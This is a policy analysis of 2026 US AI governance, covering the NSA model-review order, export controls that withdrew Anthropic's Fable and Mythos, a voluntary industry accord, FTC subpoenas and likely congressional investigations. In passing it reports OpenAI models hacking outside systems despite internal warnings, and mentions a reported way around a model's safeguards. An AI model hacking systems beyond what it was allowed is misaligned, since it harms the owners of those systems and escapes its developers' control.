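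In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower studied executive orders from 1905 to 2013. They found that divided government led presidents to issue more orders before the mid-1940s and fewer afterwards. Congress had few expert staff in the earlier period and could later watch the agencies more closely. On AI, Congress may be closer to its earlier condition, since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and few of its staff can evaluate an AI model.

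Trump has relied heavily on executive orders even with his party in control of both chambers of Congress. The orders of his second term, numbered consecutively from 14147, had reached 14409 by 2 June 2026, a total of 263 in about 16 months. Biden signed 162 in four years.

### The June order on model reviews

Order 14409 followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model." The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," whom the company and officials choose together. The designation depends only on hacking ability,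 so a model that was unusually helpful for making a biological weapon might not qualify.

A commentary on the online forum LessWrong, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, notes that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the final text sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners and no limit on how long a model can stay with them alone. Press reports of a 30-day wait before public release therefore misread the order.

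Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they planned to brief companies on it but would not say whether they would publish it. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

A company can refuse a review without breaking the law, because the order disclaims any licensing requirement and invokes no statute that gives the government power over developers. Just Security argues that a compulsory version would have needed such a statute and that courts would quickly have blocked it without one. The Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic importance, and Congress has never authorized anyone to license AI models.

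### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version of the same model. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. A company that cannot check every user's nationality has little choice but to block all users, and the public lost access to both models.

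Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates their return to 1 July, 19 days later. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards, and officials and developers had not agreed on any test for what was too dangerous to release.

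This action relied on the export control law of 2018, which Congress wrote for other purposes. The law carries fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years for willful violations, and it exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Anthropic could have raised a constitutional objection, but it would have struggled to get a judge to consider whether the evidence justified the ban.

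OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that Anthropic's experience turned a voluntary review into an approval process. The center leans left, but the free-market James Madison Institute had warned in May that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. OpenAI might have agreed to wait anyway, but its competitors cannot know that, so the threat affects them whether or not officials intended one.

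### The September accord and the SI Force

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. The companies promised to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended and to stop their AI tools from hacking in unintended ways, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no legal force.

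The same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In early October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

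The SI Force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary. They set no date for the auditors' work, so a company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a narrow contract on 30 December.

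### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, can compel companies to answer questions under existing law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had demanded information from both companies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the commission also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. If a company refuses, the commission can ask a federal judge to order compliance.

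The ban on deception also gives the accord a little legal weight. A company that told the public it had an independent auditor when it had none could face a case for misleading customers. But Trump chose the commission's leaders, and Andrew Ferguson, whom he made chairman in 2025, is also a vice chair of the SI Force. The commission would probably not bring such a case against a company the White House wanted to protect.

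| Measure | Legal basis | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| June order on model reviews | The president's authority over agencies; no statute covering developers | No penalty, but officials could turn to export controls |
| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos | Export control law | Fines and prison terms |
| September accord and its deadlines | None | No penalty |
| FTC subpoenas | Consumer protection law | Court order, then contempt of court |

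### How long the federal measures might last

Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023 had a firmer legal basis than the June order or the accord. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share their safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 448 days after Biden signed it.

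The Trump administration at first sought to remove constraints on developers. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes a July 2025 plan with more than 100 directives and an order requiring agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral. An order against state AI laws followed that December. But by May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as about to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models. Federal policy had reversed within 15 months under the same president, and it could reverse again.

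Voluntary testing of AI models survived the change from Biden to Trump. The Commerce Department set up an AI safety institute in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed the next year to let it test their models before release. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the agreements. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI signed more in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Biden's compulsory reporting ended with his presidency, while the voluntary testing grew, probably because companies and both administrations found it useful. This favors voluntary arrangements, at least where the interests of the companies and the government coincide.

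Where those interests diverge, the record is poorer. In 2023 companies also made eight safety commitments to Biden's White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on their public conduct. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have protected their weights without publishing how, so these scores could understate compliance. Without a reporting duty, outsiders can't tell which companies did.

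The 2026 pledges have the same weakness. Nobody can sue over a broken promise in the accord, and the June order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Under the order, a company that objects to how officials handle its model has little recourse, and members of the public have none.

### Whether these measures make a statute more likely

Congress may find it easier to write an existing practice into law than to invent a new one. Senators could vote to require the outside audits the White House already asks for without seeming to attack the president. The MONITOR Act takes this approach to approval before release. Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

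Members of both parties also have reason to want limits on the president's discretion. The Center for American Progress asks Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided there is public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The override would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by a simple vote. Democrats do not trust Trump with these powers. Republicans may feel the same about whoever takes office in January 2029, which gives them a motive to settle the rules while Trump can still veto a version they dislike.

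The opposite argument is that an executive regime removes the reasons to legislate, as voluntary commitments can in the pivotal-voter model. In the case with the 67th senator at 0.5 and the president at 1, the strictest law that could pass scored 2. If Trump first creates a regime that scores 1 on his own authority, he already has the policy he wants. He will veto anything stricter, the 67th senator won't vote to override him, and no law passes.

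Companies may not push for a statute either. Just Security suggests that the biggest developers gain more from influencing how the president uses his discretion than from general rules, because smaller rivals lack the same access. According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks said after the accord that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start."

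Cybersecurity offers a precedent that partly supports each argument. In February 2013, Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop voluntary security standards with industry. In December 2014, under divided government, Congress wrote that role into law, but the standards stayed voluntary. Based on this example, Congress could well do the same for outside audits or NSA reviews in 2027, but it would be more likely to copy the accord than to strengthen it.

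This might change if one of the six companies misses the 31 December deadline. When the new Congress convenes three days later, supporters of a law would have a good argument that promises are not enough. An alarming audit finding would help them more, but only if people outside the company learned of it.

### Do opposition Congresses investigate more?

Mayhew's *Divided We Govern*, the 1991 study of major laws, also tested whether divided government produces more investigations. He counted cases from 1946 to 1990 in which a committee's charges of misconduct in the executive branch reached the front page of the *New York Times* on at least 20 days. Such cases were about as common under unified government as under divided government. Democratic committees in those years often investigated Democratic administrations.

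Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler's *Investigating the President* (2016) reached a different result from Mayhew's. It covers 1898 to 2014 and counts days of investigative hearings instead of famous scandals. Divided government brought considerably more investigation in the House, especially when the parties were far apart, but the link was weaker in the Senate. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Mayhew's period had unusually low polarization and his test counted only the biggest cases. Kriner and Schickler's longer record is probably the better guide for 2027.

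They also estimated that 20 more days of hearings in a month lowered the president's approval rating by roughly 2.5 percentage points. An administration that expects this may change a policy to stop the hearings, so an investigation can have an effect even if no bill follows.

When investigations do lead to laws, the laws often come in a later Congress. In 1975 and 1976, with a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed illegal surveillance by intelligence agencies. Congress required warrants for much of that surveillance in 1978, under unified government. Hearings on AI in 2027 might likewise matter most in 2029, when members would have a record of what went wrong and a better chance to act on it.

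### What a subpoena can force into the open

A subpoena orders a person to testify or hand over documents. Many House chairs can issue one alone, and Senate committees can normally do so by majority vote, so Democrats will need no Republican help. Congress does not have to accept a company's claim that documents are trade secrets. Committees can also examine classified material, including the NSA's tests, in private.

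The most useful targets would be documents that the public knows exist but has not seen. One is the review framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes its secrecy, and several senators have asked the administration about it in letters, which officials can ignore. Others are the records behind the Fable withdrawal, the auditors' contracts, and the internal warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed months before their models hacked outside systems. A committee could also ask every developer how many such incidents it has had, which no federal law now requires developers to report.

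Congressional subpoenas can be slow to enforce. Either chamber can hold a witness in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and Trump's department is unlikely to charge his own officials. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

Congress can compel companies more easily than federal officials because companies cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. The Senate can also sue companies directly under a 1978 law that does not cover federal officials acting in their official capacity. In 2016 it voted 96 to 0 to sue the chief executive of Backpage, a website that ran advertisements for prostitution, after he defied a subpoena. A judge ordered him to comply that August. The investigating committee published its report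 in January 2017, and a law enacted in April 2018 made such sites easier to sue. Even with support in both parties and a repellent defendant, the process took about two and a half years from subpoena to law.

### Committee plans for 2027

The first target is likely to be Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. In early December, members of both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Hashim and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick will appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, that subpoenas for Nvidia's board look likely, and that many more hearings should follow once Democrats take over. Export enforcement has little to do with whether models are safe, but the same committees will question the Commerce Department about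 both.

The rest of the agenda consists mostly of predictions. Bracy lists AI governance and oversight of the FTC as possible priorities for the Senate Commerce Committee, and surveillance and competition for Judiciary. House Oversight could examine how agencies use AI. Omer Tene, a lawyer at Goodwin, expects Congress to question the FTC about the cases it chooses not to bring as well as those it brings. Several Washington law firms are already hiring people to defend clients in investigations.

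An investigation of the companies would be more likely to help a bill pass than one of the White House. Republicans joined in questioning Huang while their party controlled Congress, and senators such as Josh Hawley might do the same with OpenAI. Hearings on whether Trump punished Anthropic for political reasons would more likely split the committee along party lines, making Republican votes for cloture harder to get.

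Democrats are not united either. Bracy notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to curb the development of superintelligence and pause new data centers, while Representative Scott Peters of California calls the debate "pretty populist." Hearings would let all of them criticize the industry without agreeing on a remedy, but would also take up committee time that supporters of a statute need for markups in the spring of 2027.
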